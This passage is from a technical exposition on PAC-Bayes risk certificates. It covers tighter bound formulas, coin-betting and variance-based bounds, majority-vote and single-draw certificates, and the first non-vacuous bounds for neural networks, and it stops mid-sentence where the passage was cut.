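García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved two tighter formulas. The simpler one is

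R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K + √(2·r(Q)·K).

It replaces the 2K in a 2013 formula by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin with K. With zero training error, this halves the bound from 0.0073 to 0.0036. In the test case, the bound falls from 0.0393 to 0.0357, still above the 0.0344 obtained by inversion. Their other formula multiplies K by 1 − r(Q) in the refined Pinsker form, which helps at higher error rates.

The formula used for training also determines how much mistakes count relative to KL divergence. In the test case, differentiating the inverted bound shows that one additional training mistake raises it as much as an additional 0.56 nats of KL divergence. For the square-root form, the equivalent is only 0.17 nats, so training on that form keeps the posterior too close to the prior and accepts too many mistakes.

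García-Pérez and colleagues saw the effect of this exchange rate in a network with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST. Training on the refined Pinsker formula gave a certificate of 0.425 for the error rate, while their simpler formula gave 0.335. They also showed how to compute the gradient of the inverted bound directly, without a closed formula, and this gave 0.356. All three objectives used a bounded log loss in place of the error rate, which distorts the exchange rate again. When they corrected for this and tuned the weight of the KL divergence separately for each objective, all three certificates came to 0.315. So most of the improvement from 0.425 came from a better balance in training, which tuning the weight in the old formula also achieves.

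### Using the variance of the losses

With a 0-1 loss, the error rate determines the variance. A loss with intermediate values can have a high average and still vary little, but the bounds so far use only the average, so they cannot take advantage of the low variance. For example, a predictor whose loss is 0.25 on half of the training examples and 0.35 on the other half has an average loss of 0.30. With the same n, KL divergence and δ, inversion gives a bound of 0.340, the same as for a predictor that is wrong on 30% of the examples.

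Empirical-Bernstein bounds use the variance of the losses on the sample. Tolstikhin and Seldin proved the first PAC-Bayes bound of this kind in 2013. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, derive a version whose penalty, for small K, is approximately

√(2·V(Q)·K) + 2K,

where V(Q) is the sample variance of each predictor's losses, averaged over the posterior. For the steady predictor, V is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.312. For the 2% error rate the same formula gives 0.039, which is worse than inversion. The variance there is no smaller than the error rate already implies, and the extra 2K is a pure loss. Empirical-Bernstein bounds therefore pay off for graded losses with low variance and large samples, for which 2K is small.

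Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj (2019) split the sample and compare each predictor's losses with those of a predictor trained on the other half. Their variance term measures the difference between these losses, so it can be small for a stable learning algorithm even if the error rate is high. Jang and colleagues count this bound among the numerically tightest but say that its dependence on the particular problem makes theoretical comparison hard.

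Jang and colleagues' own bound starts from a game. For a fixed predictor f with true risk R(f), a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each example that the loss will be above or below R(f). If the gambler stakes a fraction b of the current wealth, a loss of ℓ multiplies the wealth by 1 + b(ℓ − R(f)). The game is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A known betting strategy guarantees at least 1/√(πn), approximately, of what the best constant b would have earned in hindsight. Averaging over the prior and changing the measure then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

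E_Q[ max_b Σ log(1 + b(ℓ_i(f) − R(f))) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(√(πn)/δ), approximately,

where the sum runs over the n training losses of f. If we try out a value of R(f) that is far too high, the gambler would have become very rich by betting on low losses, so the inequality rules that value out. The bound on R(Q) is the largest average risk that it still permits.

The gambler can exploit any regularity in the losses, including low variance. The bound for the steady predictor is 0.304. For 0-1 losses, the logarithm of the best wealth is exactly n·kl(r(f)‖R(f)), so the result is nearly the same as with inversion. The coin-betting bound is still tighter if the predictors in the posterior have different error rates, because it averages their divergences instead of first averaging the error rates.

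The table compares the bounds on the true risk in three cases, each with 30,000 examples, a KL divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.035. It assumes that all predictors in the posterior have the same training losses.

| Form of the bound | 2% errors | 30% errors | Losses of 0.25 or 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.063 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Refined Pinsker | 0.036 | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| Simpler 2025 formula | 0.036 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
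| Binary KL, inverted | 0.034 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Catoni, with the best λ fixed in advance | 0.034 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.039 | 0.347 | 0.312 |
| Coin betting | 0.034 | 0.340 | 0.304 |

Jang and colleagues tested their coin-betting bound on small synthetic problems with up to 32,768 examples, and it was consistently tighter than the square-root, Maurer and empirical-Bernstein bounds. It also holds for all sample sizes at once, so we may keep collecting data and stop when the bound is low enough. It is harder to compute, because the search for the largest average risk has one unknown for every predictor in the posterior. For a continuous class they sample predictors from the posterior, and their guarantee for this procedure multiplies the right-hand side of the inequality by e. In the test case, that factor alone would raise the bound from 0.034 to 0.046, so plain inversion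 is the better choice for a neural network's error rate. There is also no known formula for the posterior that minimises the coin-betting bound, whereas the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound in the previous section.

### Replacing the KL divergence

All these versions use the KL divergence, which comes from the change of measure. Other change-of-measure inequalities lead to other divergences. The Rényi divergence, which has a parameter α, approaches the KL divergence as α tends to 1 and is never smaller than it for α above 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Bounds that use the χ² divergence can handle unbounded losses. However, in the version that Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj proved in 2018, the penalty grows with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). For δ = 0.035, these values are 29 and 3.4.

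The Wasserstein distance measures how far we would have to move the prior's probability, on average, to turn it into the posterior. It stays finite for a posterior on a single setting of continuous weights, for which the KL divergence is infinite. But bounds that use it typically require the loss to change only slowly as the weights change, and for deep networks the limit we can prove on that rate is usually very large.

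Neither alternative is a straightforward improvement on the KL divergence. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024) prove, in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, what they describe as the first high-probability bound that uses a divergence tighter than KL. Up to constants and logarithms, their penalty grows like √(KL·TV/n) instead of √(KL/n). TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the prior and posterior give to any one set of predictors. It is at most 1, so the new rate is never worse.

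Replacing the KL divergence with KL·TV, its product with the total variation distance, helps a lot when the posterior mostly matches the prior but a small part of it is very different. In one published example, the posterior puts 99% of its weight on the prior, a Gaussian, and 1% on a Gaussian a hundred times as wide. The KL divergence is at least 48 nats, while KL·TV is at most 0.5.

Training a network usually brings TV close to 1. If it moves 200 weights by one prior standard deviation each, the KL divergence is 100 nats, but the prior and posterior barely overlap, so TV is practically 1. The new rate is then the same as the old one, and which bound is smaller depends on the constants. When the posterior is the prior restricted to a set and the KL divergence is 100 nats, the explicit bound from Kuzborskij and colleagues adds about 0.19 to the training error in the test case, against 0.043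 for the square-root form. They also give a version for the binary KL divergence, with a somewhat weaker dependence on TV. They present no numerical comparison on trained networks and leave open whether a still better divergence exists.

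## What exactly is guaranteed, and for which predictor?

In the previous section's test case (30,000 examples, 2% training error, a KL divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.035), inverting the binary KL divergence gives a bound of 3.4%. This is the model's risk certificate, and what it guarantees depends on every condition in the theorem.

### The guarantee, phrase by phrase

The probability 1 − δ is over samples, so the theorem limits how often the whole procedure gives a false certificate. It does not give a 96.5% probability that this one model's true risk is below 3.4%.

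The difference matters when people select certificates. Suppose 1,000 teams each study a problem with two labels assigned by fair coin toss, so every predictor has a true risk of 0.5. On average, at most 35 teams will draw a sample that yields a certificate below 0.5. If only those teams publish, every published certificate is false, even though each team calculated correctly.

Because the bound holds for every posterior at once, someone who trains 500 networks with different learning rates can report the lowest of the 500 certificates without a correction, as long as all use the same prior and the same n. Trying several priors requires a correction. Alquier divides δ among them, so a prior with share p adds log(1/p) to the KL divergence. With 1,000 equally weighted priors, this adds 6.9 nats and raises the certificate from 3.44% to 3.49%. Trying several values of λ requires the same correction,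 as the earlier lists of candidates showed.

A poor prior gives a looser but still valid certificate. With a KL divergence of 1,000 nats instead of 100, the certificate would be 7.9%, and with 10,000 nats it would be 34%.

The risk is an average over inputs, so the bound does not limit the worst case. With ten equally common classes, an error rate of 3.4% could mean errors on 34% of the images in one class. The risk is also an average over the posterior, so if it is 3.4%, up to 34% of the posterior's weight may lie on predictors with an error rate of 10%.

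Finally, the new examples must come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the certificate is 3.4% but a tenth of future images come from a new kind of camera. We can then conclude only that the error rate is at most 0.9 × 3.4% + 10%, or about 13%. The same problem arises when people use a language model on text unlike the data used to compute its certificate.

A certificate also does not show whether more data or a different posterior would do better. Alquier distinguishes such empirical bounds from oracle bounds, which compare the learned predictor with the lowest true risk in the class. Oracle bounds show how fast the gap closes as n grows, but they contain unknown true risks, so they cannot serve as certificates.

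### From the Gibbs predictor to a majority vote

The Gibbs predictor is random, so it may classify the same image differently on two occasions. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs a consistent answer.

If the loss is convex in the prediction, Jensen's inequality implies that the averaged prediction has a risk no higher than that of the Gibbs predictor, so a bound on the Gibbs risk also holds for the averaged prediction. With squared error, the averaged prediction's risk is lower by exactly the variance of the individual predictions, averaged over inputs.

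The 0-1 loss is not convex, and the natural substitute for averaging is the majority vote, which returns the label with the most posterior weight. (PAC-Bayes papers often call this vote the Bayes classifier and its risk the Bayes risk. It is not the Bayes error, the lowest risk that any predictor could have.) If the vote is wrong on an input, predictors with at least half of the weight are wrong there, so the Gibbs predictor errs on that input with probability at least one half. Averaging over inputs gives

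R(vote) ≤ 2·R(Q).

In the test case, the vote therefore has a certificate of 6.9%.

Leblanc and Germain derive the factor from an exact relation. For any single predictor f, let a be the error rate of the Gibbs predictor on the inputs that f gets right, and b its error rate on the inputs that f gets wrong. If a and b differ, then

R(f) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a).

The majority vote's error rate can be up to twice the Gibbs predictor's. The vote errs only when at least half the weight is on wrong predictors, so the Gibbs predictor errs with probability at least 0.5 on those inputs. The factor reaches two when exactly half the weight is on wrong predictors on those inputs and none is on the rest. For example, suppose 100 equally weighted predictors are all right on 90% of inputs, exactly 50 of them are wrong on the other 10%, and a tie counts as an error. The Gibbs predictor then errs on 5% of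 inputs and the vote on 10%.

The vote usually errs less often than the Gibbs predictor because the errors of different predictors partly cancel out. If 101 predictors each err independently on 30% of inputs, the vote errs on only about 0.001% of inputs. The factor-two bound gives 60% because it does not depend on how the errors overlap.

Two other bounds take the overlap into account. Let e be the joint error, the probability that two predictors drawn independently from the posterior both err on a new input. When the vote is wrong, this probability is at least 1/4 for that input, which leads to the second-order bound,

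R(vote) ≤ 4e.

With two classes we can also use the disagreement d, the probability that two such predictors give different labels. If R(Q) is below one half, the C-bound is

R(vote) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2·R(Q))² / (1 − 2d).

The C-bound follows from Cantelli's inequality, which uses both the mean and the variance of the weight on wrong predictors. According to *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026), if R(Q) is at most d, the C-bound is the smallest of the three bounds and the factor-two bound is the largest. Otherwise, the factor-two bound is the smallest.

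| | 50 of 100 wrong together | 101 independent predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs predictor's error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Factor-two bound | 10% | 60% |
| Second-order bound | 10% | 37% |
| C-bound | 10% | 4.9% |
| True error rate of the vote | 10% | 0.001% |

The table uses the true values of e and d, which in practice we have to bound from the sample. Both quantities involve pairs of predictors, so the KL divergence counts twice in their bounds, and this can outweigh the gain from using them. Leblanc and Germain compared the bounds on 12 datasets, training each vote to minimise its own bound. The factor-two bound gave a lower certificate than the second-order bound on all 12, and a lower one than the C-bound on all seven two-class datasets.

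They also propose a partition bound, which uses the fact that many sets of weights cannot be divided into two equal halves. With three equally weighted predictors, for example, the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. In the experiments, this bound was never worse than the others. The table gives the results, in percentages, for Adult, a two-class dataset, and for MNIST.

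| Bound minimised | Adult: certificate | Adult: test error | MNIST: certificate | MNIST: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 46.9 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 8.0 |
| Second order | 52.9 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Partition | 23.2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 22.6 |

The votes with the lowest certificates were not the most accurate. On MNIST, minimising the partition bound led to five times as many test errors as minimising the second-order bound. This is probably because the factor approaches 1 when one predictor has almost all of the weight, which leaves the other predictors unable to correct its mistakes. When Leblanc and Germain used a different family of posteriors on MNIST, the partition bound was 31.3% for a vote with a test error of 4.3%.

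For a neural network with a Gaussian posterior over the weights, a majority vote requires running many sampled networks on each input. The factor-two bound does not cover the network whose weights are the posterior means, which is a different predictor. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception, because the symmetry of the Gaussian makes the vote agree with the classifier at the mean.

### A certificate for a single draw

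We can also draw one predictor from the posterior, keep it and use it for every input. A PAC-Bayes bound for this predictor goes by the name of a disintegrated bound. According to *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021), the idea goes back to 2007 works by Olivier Catoni and by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. In its binary-KL form, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of f from Q,

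kl(r(f)‖R(f)) ≤ [ log(Q(f)/P(f)) + log(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The log-ratio of the posterior and prior densities at the chosen f replaces the KL divergence. The average of this log-ratio over the posterior is the KL divergence, so the penalty is the same on average.

The proof starts as before, but instead of averaging over Q at the end, it applies Markov's inequality to the random pair of sample and predictor. The bound therefore no longer holds for all posteriors at once. We have to fix the rule that turns a sample into a posterior, and choosing the best of 500 training runs now adds log 500, or 6.2 nats. Drawing 100 networks from one posterior and keeping the one with the lowest certificate adds 4.6 nats.

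The penalty also depends on which network is drawn. Suppose the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same width and a KL divergence of 100 nats. The log-ratio then varies between draws with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 nats. If the drawn network has a training error of 2%, its certificate typically lies between 3.3% and 3.5%, compared with 3.4% for the Gibbs predictor.

Another version replaces the log-ratio with the Rényi divergence between the whole posterior and the prior. This divergence does not vary with the draw and is easier to minimise in training, but the resulting bound is looser. With the Rényi parameter at 1.5, the same example gives a bound of 3.9%.

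Bastian and colleagues apply both versions to majority votes. Like Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues in 2021, they put the prior and posterior on the weights of the vote, so each draw is a complete, fixed vote. The bound then applies to the vote's own error rate and needs no factor of two. In their experiments, the certificates for a single drawn vote were much tighter than those from the factor-two, second-order and binomial bounds, which were all vacuous on a protein dataset. (The binomial bound is based on how often at least half of many drawn voters are wrong.) The single-draw certificates were only slightly looser than those for a randomised vote, and test errors were similar. However, when the voters were trees learned from the same data, the bound covered the average risk of two votes, each evaluated on the half of the data that its trees had not used.

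### Estimating the posterior average

A certificate for the Gibbs predictor requires its training error r(Q), an average over all networks in the posterior. For a neural network, there is no formula for this average, so we draw m networks, measure their training errors and take the mean. This mean is itself an estimate and can be too low. The usual remedy is to bound r(Q) with a second, smaller failure probability δ′. With probability at least 1 − δ′, r(Q) is no larger than the highest value q for which

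kl(mean‖q) ≤ log(1/δ′)/m.

We then put q in the PAC-Bayes bound in place of r(Q), and the total failure probability is δ + δ′.

Suppose the mean training error in the test case is 2% and δ′ = 0.01. With 1,000 sampled networks, q is 3.65% and the final certificate rises from 3.4% to 5.5%. With 150,000 networks, q is 2.1% and the certificate is 3.6%, but this requires 4.5 billion predictions on the 30,000 examples. The disintegrated bound needs only one pass through the data, because it uses the training error of a single network.

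### Certifying an unmodified network

Most practitioners have one network with fixed weights, trained in the ordinary way, without a prior or a posterior. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave this target network as it is and certify it through a second predictor, the surrogate. If the target f is wrong on an input, then either the surrogate h is also wrong or the two give different labels. Therefore

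R(f) ≤ R(h) + P[f and h give different labels].

We choose a surrogate for which we have a good bound on R(h). We can measure the second term, the rate at which the two networks disagree, using unlabelled inputs that neither network trained on. If they disagree on k of m such inputs, the binomial distribution gives an exact upper limit on this rate, which is the highest rate at which k or fewer disagreements would still have probability δ. If the surrogate is randomised, we average the disagreement over the posterior using the sampling procedure above, and the limit is slightly looser.

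In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the target was a ResNet18 image classifier with a test error of 5.84%. To build a PAC-Bayes surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues trained another ResNet18 on 60% or 70% of the training data, put Gaussian distributions around its weights and trained these further. The surrogate had a test error of 11.33% and a certificate of 14.04%. The target's certificate was 28.13% at 99% confidence, so the disagreement between surrogate and target added about 14 percentage points.

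This certificate would be loose even if both of its terms were known exactly. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates, here 5.5 percentage points, so the surrogate's additional errors count twice, once as errors and once as disagreements. The bound would still be at least 16.8%, almost three times the target's test error.

The best certificate, 17.36%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data (a random coreset). The remaining training examples serve as a test set for the surrogate, so its certificate is a test-set bound that doesn't depend on the network's complexity. Certificates that include a complexity penalty were worse, at 35.06% for a compressed network and 57.13% for Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm that selects a small set of training examples sufficient to reproduce the network. On MNIST, where the target's test error was 0.50%,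 the random coreset gave 1.79% and the PAC-Bayes surrogate 4.83%.

These are large improvements on earlier bounds for unmodified networks. For the ResNet18, a bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10²¹ percent, and one based on partitioning the input space was 90.58%, slightly worse than random guessing. The problem is much easier with labels, though. If the target network misclassified 5.84% of 9,000 unseen labelled images, a test-set bound would certify an error rate of at most about 6.5% at the same confidence. The method is therefore most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels for them are expensive.

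A PAC-Bayes bound on disagreement can also compare two networks when neither has a useful bound on its own error. Bazinet and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify product reviews, then rounded their weights to 4 bits each. In the best cases, the bound on disagreement between the original and rounded models was about 2%, so rounding raised the error rate by at most about two percentage points.

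### Unbounded losses, dependent data and repeated looks

The derivation assumed a loss between 0 and 1, independent examples and a sample size fixed in advance. We can relax each assumption, but this usually weakens the guarantee.

Without any limit on the loss, no guarantee can be computed from the sample alone. Suppose a predictor's loss is zero except on one input in a million, where it is ten million. The true risk is 10, but 97% of samples of 30,000 examples do not contain the rare input and have an average loss of zero.

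The simplest way to handle the unbounded log loss is to cap it. Bazinet and colleagues do this by mixing the predicted probabilities with a small uniform share, which limits the loss to 9.21 nats for ten classes. The guarantee then applies to the capped loss, and the square-root penalty is 9.21 times as large as for a loss between 0 and 1.

The other option is to assume something about the distribution. The proof needs an upper limit on the average of exp(tn[R(f) − r(f)]). For a non-negative loss, even an unbounded one, it is enough that every predictor's average squared loss is at most some known number M. The term 1/(8nλ) then becomes M/(2nλ), and the rest of the bound stays the same. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024), by Borja Rodríguez-Gálvez, Ragnar Thobaben and Mikael Skoglund, proves bounds of this kind that have no λ to choose. However, M depends on the unknown distribution, and we cannot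 simply estimate it from the sample, because the sample may have missed the rare large losses.

A certificate can be false if it ignores dependence in the data. Suppose the 30,000 images in the test case are 300 different images, each repeated 100 times. The formula still gives 3.4%, but with n = 300, the number of independent examples, and the same KL divergence, it gives 36%. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, cause a milder version of the same problem.

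A weaker guarantee holds when data arrive in sequence and each example may depend on the earlier ones. The proof multiplies n expectations, one per example. To allow for this dependence, we can take each expectation given the past, and each factor is still at most exp(t²/8). The bound keeps its form, but R(f) becomes the average, over the n steps, of the expected loss at each step given what came before. This average describes the period in which we collected the data, and it applies to the future only if the process continues to behave in the same way.

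The guarantee holds for a sample size n fixed in advance, so it does not cover recomputing the bound as data come in and stopping when we like the result. Even for one fixed predictor, the Hoeffding bound from the first section is certain to fail at some sample size if we check it after every new example forever, unless the loss is constant. This is because the random fluctuations of the average loss eventually exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

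One remedy is to divide δ among the looks, for example by giving the k-th look a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). At the hundredth look, this adds 9.2 nats and raises the certificate in the test case from 3.44% to 3.51%.

In *A Unified Recipe for Deriving (Time-Uniform) PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023), Ben Chugg, Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas instead prove versions of the standard bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, including versions for dependent data. They treat the quantity W from the original proof as a gambler's wealth, as in the coin-betting bound, so they can use Ville's inequality in place of Markov's, which covers only one sample size.

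The bound with λ gives this protection with no extra term if we fix the product nλ in advance. But the term 1/(8nλ) then no longer shrinks as the sample grows, so a value of nλ that works well for 1,000 examples works poorly for a million. Bounds that stay tight across all sample sizes need a further term, which can grow as slowly as log log n.

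## How were the first useful bounds for neural networks obtained?

To get a useful PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network, we need a distribution over its weights that makes few training errors and has a small KL divergence from a prior fixed in advance. The first method, from 2001, added random noise to the weights of a small trained network. Later methods optimised the noise, and more recent ones trained the prior on part of the data.

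### Adding noise to a trained network

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana studied networks with two hidden units on two binary classification problems. One was synthetic, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which depended on the label. The other was Adult, with 200 training examples. Their prior was a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, and their posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

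They chose the posterior's variances one weight at a time. For each weight, they searched for the amount of noise that lowered the training accuracy by a fixed amount, five percentage points on the synthetic problem and one on Adult, while the other weights stayed fixed. Adding noise to all the weights together lowered the accuracy too much, so they shrank all the variances by a common factor until the drop in accuracy was back at the target. A weight that hardly affects the output tolerates a lot of noise, so its posterior can stay close to the prior and add little to the KL divergence.

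The resulting bounds were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best existing bounds for networks without noise. The noise raised the true error rate only slightly. On the Adult dataset, the increase was about half a percentage point, half as much as the increase in training error.

The bound also fell and then rose during training, as the true error does when a network overfits, but its minimum was only a rough guide to when to stop. The bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on Adult.

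This method does not scale to large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that a single weight among millions often has a negligible effect on the training error, so testing weights one by one does not show how much noise they tolerate together.

### Optimising the noise

Dziugaite and Roy let gradient descent choose the noise. They turned MNIST into a problem with two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9, and trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 images in the ordinary way. Starting from the trained weights, they then searched for the Gaussian posterior with the lowest bound. The posterior has two adjustable numbers per weight, a mean and a standard deviation. The objective was

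r̃(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + 2·log j + log(π²n/(6δ))] / (2(n − 1)) ).

Here r̃(Q), which stands in for the error rate, is the log loss in bits on the training examples, averaged over the posterior. The second term is the square-root penalty with slightly older constants than those used above, and 2·log j accounts for choosing the prior's variance after seeing the data. At each of 200,000 steps, they drew one random perturbation of the weights and followed the gradient of the objective at the perturbed weights.

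The prior has one variance σ² for all weights, and nobody knows the best value beforehand. Langford and Caruana had applied the union bound to a list of values, and Dziugaite and Roy did the same with the list σ² = 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each value is 1% smaller than the one before. The j-th value gets the share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and these shares add up to 1. At σ² = e⁻⁶, where they started the search, j is about 370 and the correction adds 12 nats. The KL divergences in their experiments were above 5,000 nats, so choosing the variance this way barely loosened the bound.

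After the search, they rounded σ² to a value on the list, estimated the Gibbs predictor's training error from 150,000 sampled networks, and inverted the binary KL divergence. The table gives the results at 96.5% confidence.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Test error, original network | Test error, Gibbs predictor | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
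| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. The bound increased only slowly with the size of the network. The largest network had seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence was only about one and a half times as large.

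The last row shows the advantage of PAC-Bayes over the class-wide penalties in the first section, which must be the same for real and random labels. For the same architecture, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior was 39 times as large with random labels as with real ones. Even then, the Gibbs predictor got 11% of the random training labels wrong.

The bounds are still about five to six times the Gibbs predictor's test error. For the first network, the bound would be about 3.4% if the KL divergence were zero, so the KL divergence accounts for almost the whole gap. The bound applies to the noisy network rather than the original, and the noisy network's test error is about twice as high.

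### Why distance from initialisation and flat minima matter

Let w_i be the value of weight i at random initialisation, before any training, and let m_i and s_i be the mean and standard deviation of its posterior. If the prior has mean w_i and standard deviation σ, the Gaussian formula from the second section, summed over all weights, becomes

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_i { (m_i − w_i)²/(2σ²) + ½·[ s_i²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s_i²) ] }.

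The first term measures how far the weight has moved from its starting value, in units of the prior's width. Even a large weight adds nothing to this term if it has not moved.

The expression in square brackets compares the two widths and is zero when they are equal. If the posterior is wider than the prior, s_i²/σ² dominates, and if it is narrower, the logarithm does. In practice the logarithm matters more, because keeping the training error low usually requires a posterior narrower than the prior.

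The two parts are linked through σ. For a given posterior, the KL divergence is smallest when σ² is the average over all weights of (m_i − w_i)² + s_i². Substituting this value, everything except the logarithms cancels and leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ½·Σ_i log(σ²/s_i²).

If the weights have moved far, σ has to be large, and every weight whose posterior is much narrower than σ adds to the sum. The divergence is therefore small if most weights can tolerate noise about as large as the typical distance that weights have moved. In the first network in the table, the divergence is 0.011 nats per weight. Assuming the search found the best σ, a typical posterior standard deviation was only about 1% smaller than the prior's, so most weights hardly differed from random noise around their starting values.

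A minimum of the training error is called flat if the error stays low when we change the weights by a moderate amount in any direction. Around a flat minimum the posterior can be wide and still have low training error, so the logarithms are small. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better because we can describe their weights with less precision. Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that ordinary training finds good solutions only if a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Their results fit this hypothesis. With real labels, the original trained weights were closer to the centre of the optimised posterior than a typical draw from it was, so the search had found a wide region around them. With random labels, the centre moved a long way from the trained weights.

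Langford and Caruana had centred the prior at zero. Dziugaite and Roy found that centring it at the random initialisation gave much better bounds. For a network with 471,000 weights and σ² = e⁻⁶, a prior centred at zero adds an average of 0.25 nats per weight to the KL divergence before training. The total is about 118,000 nats, or more than two for each training image.

Dziugaite and Roy explain the improvement by symmetry. Reordering the hidden units in a layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A zero-mean prior spreads its probability over all these equivalent versions, while training finds only one. In principle, we could spread the posterior over all of them too, which would lower the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of their number, or log(600!) ≈ 3,200 nats for a layer of 600 units. But they could not find a practical way to compute the KL divergence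 for so many versions. The random initialisation already favours one version, and the trained weights are likely to stay near it.

### Training the prior on part of the data

The initialisation says nothing about the task, so the posterior has to cover the whole distance to a good network. We can shorten this distance by training the prior. Since the prior may depend on data that we do not use to compute the bound, we can split the sample, train the prior on the first part and compute the bound on the n₂ examples in the second part. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) spells out, the bound becomes

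kl(r₂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P₁) + log(2√n₂/δ) ] / n₂,

where P₁ is the trained prior and r₂(Q) is the training error on the second part. The posterior can still use all the data.

In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006) trained a prior for support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with a wide margin. The trained prior gave tighter bounds than the original one. Choosing the classifier's settings with the bound took much less computation than cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on another, and the results compared favourably.

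Training the prior on some of the data leaves a smaller n₂ for the bound. If a prior fixed without data gives a KL divergence of 1,000 nats on 50,000 examples, the divergence term is 0.02 nats per example. If we train the prior on half of the examples, the divergence has to fall slightly below 500 nats, because of the logarithmic term, before the bound's complexity term shrinks. If it falls to 100 nats, the divergence term is 0.004 nats per example.

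An alternative is to train the prior on the whole sample but limit its dependence on any single example. Differential privacy does this by requiring that replacing one example change the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* proves a PAC-Bayes bound for such priors, with a correction for reusing the data. In the experiments, the prior was trained by gradient descent with added noise, which is differentially private in the limit of infinitely many steps but had no such guarantee for a finite number. On MNIST with ten classes, the lowest bound was 21%, for a Gibbs predictor with a test error of 12%. A more accurate predictor with a test error of 6% had a bound of 65%.

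Splitting the sample can help even if we know the data distribution. We could then use the ideal prior from the second section, the average posterior over all samples, but Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, showed that this prior can be worse than one learned from part of the sample. With the ideal prior, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the weights, which measures how much the weights depend on the sample. If the prior is learned from the first part of the sample, only the dependence on the second part counts. Splitting therefore helps if the first part accounts for much more than its share of the dependence.

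One constructed example has 100 training points. Training a linear classifier uses each point once, with a step size of 1/t for the t-th point. Most input dimensions are pure noise, which accumulates in the weights. The first 24 points contribute about 98% of the variance of this noise because their steps are larger. The bound is provably above 1 with the ideal prior chosen without data, but about 0.15 with the ideal prior chosen using the first 24 points.

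Neural networks behave similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one copy of a network on all the data and another on only the first portion, with the same initialisation and the same order of examples at the start. The two copies ended up with similar weights, and more so when the first portion was larger. Most of the variability of training therefore seems to arise early. The second copy can serve as the mean of the prior, and the bound then depends on the squared distance between the two copies divided by the number of remaining examples.

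With this prior and a posterior centred on the weights found by ordinary training, they got a bound of about 11% on MNIST, which they compared with 46% from a 2019 bound based on compressing the network. The bound became looser the longer they trained, because the extra training moved the weights in ways the prior could not account for.

### Training on the bound

Dziugaite and colleagues then combined a trained prior with a posterior that minimises the bound, using a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. With the best split of the data, the Gibbs predictor had a test error of about 20%, compared with 16% for ordinary training, and a bound of about 23% at 95% confidence. The test error kept falling until the prior used around 90% of the data.

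Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, made the most thorough study of this approach. An earlier version of the work, *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), reported that initial experiments on CIFAR-10 gave certificates three times as high as the test error. The 2020 version trained the prior first and proceeded as follows:

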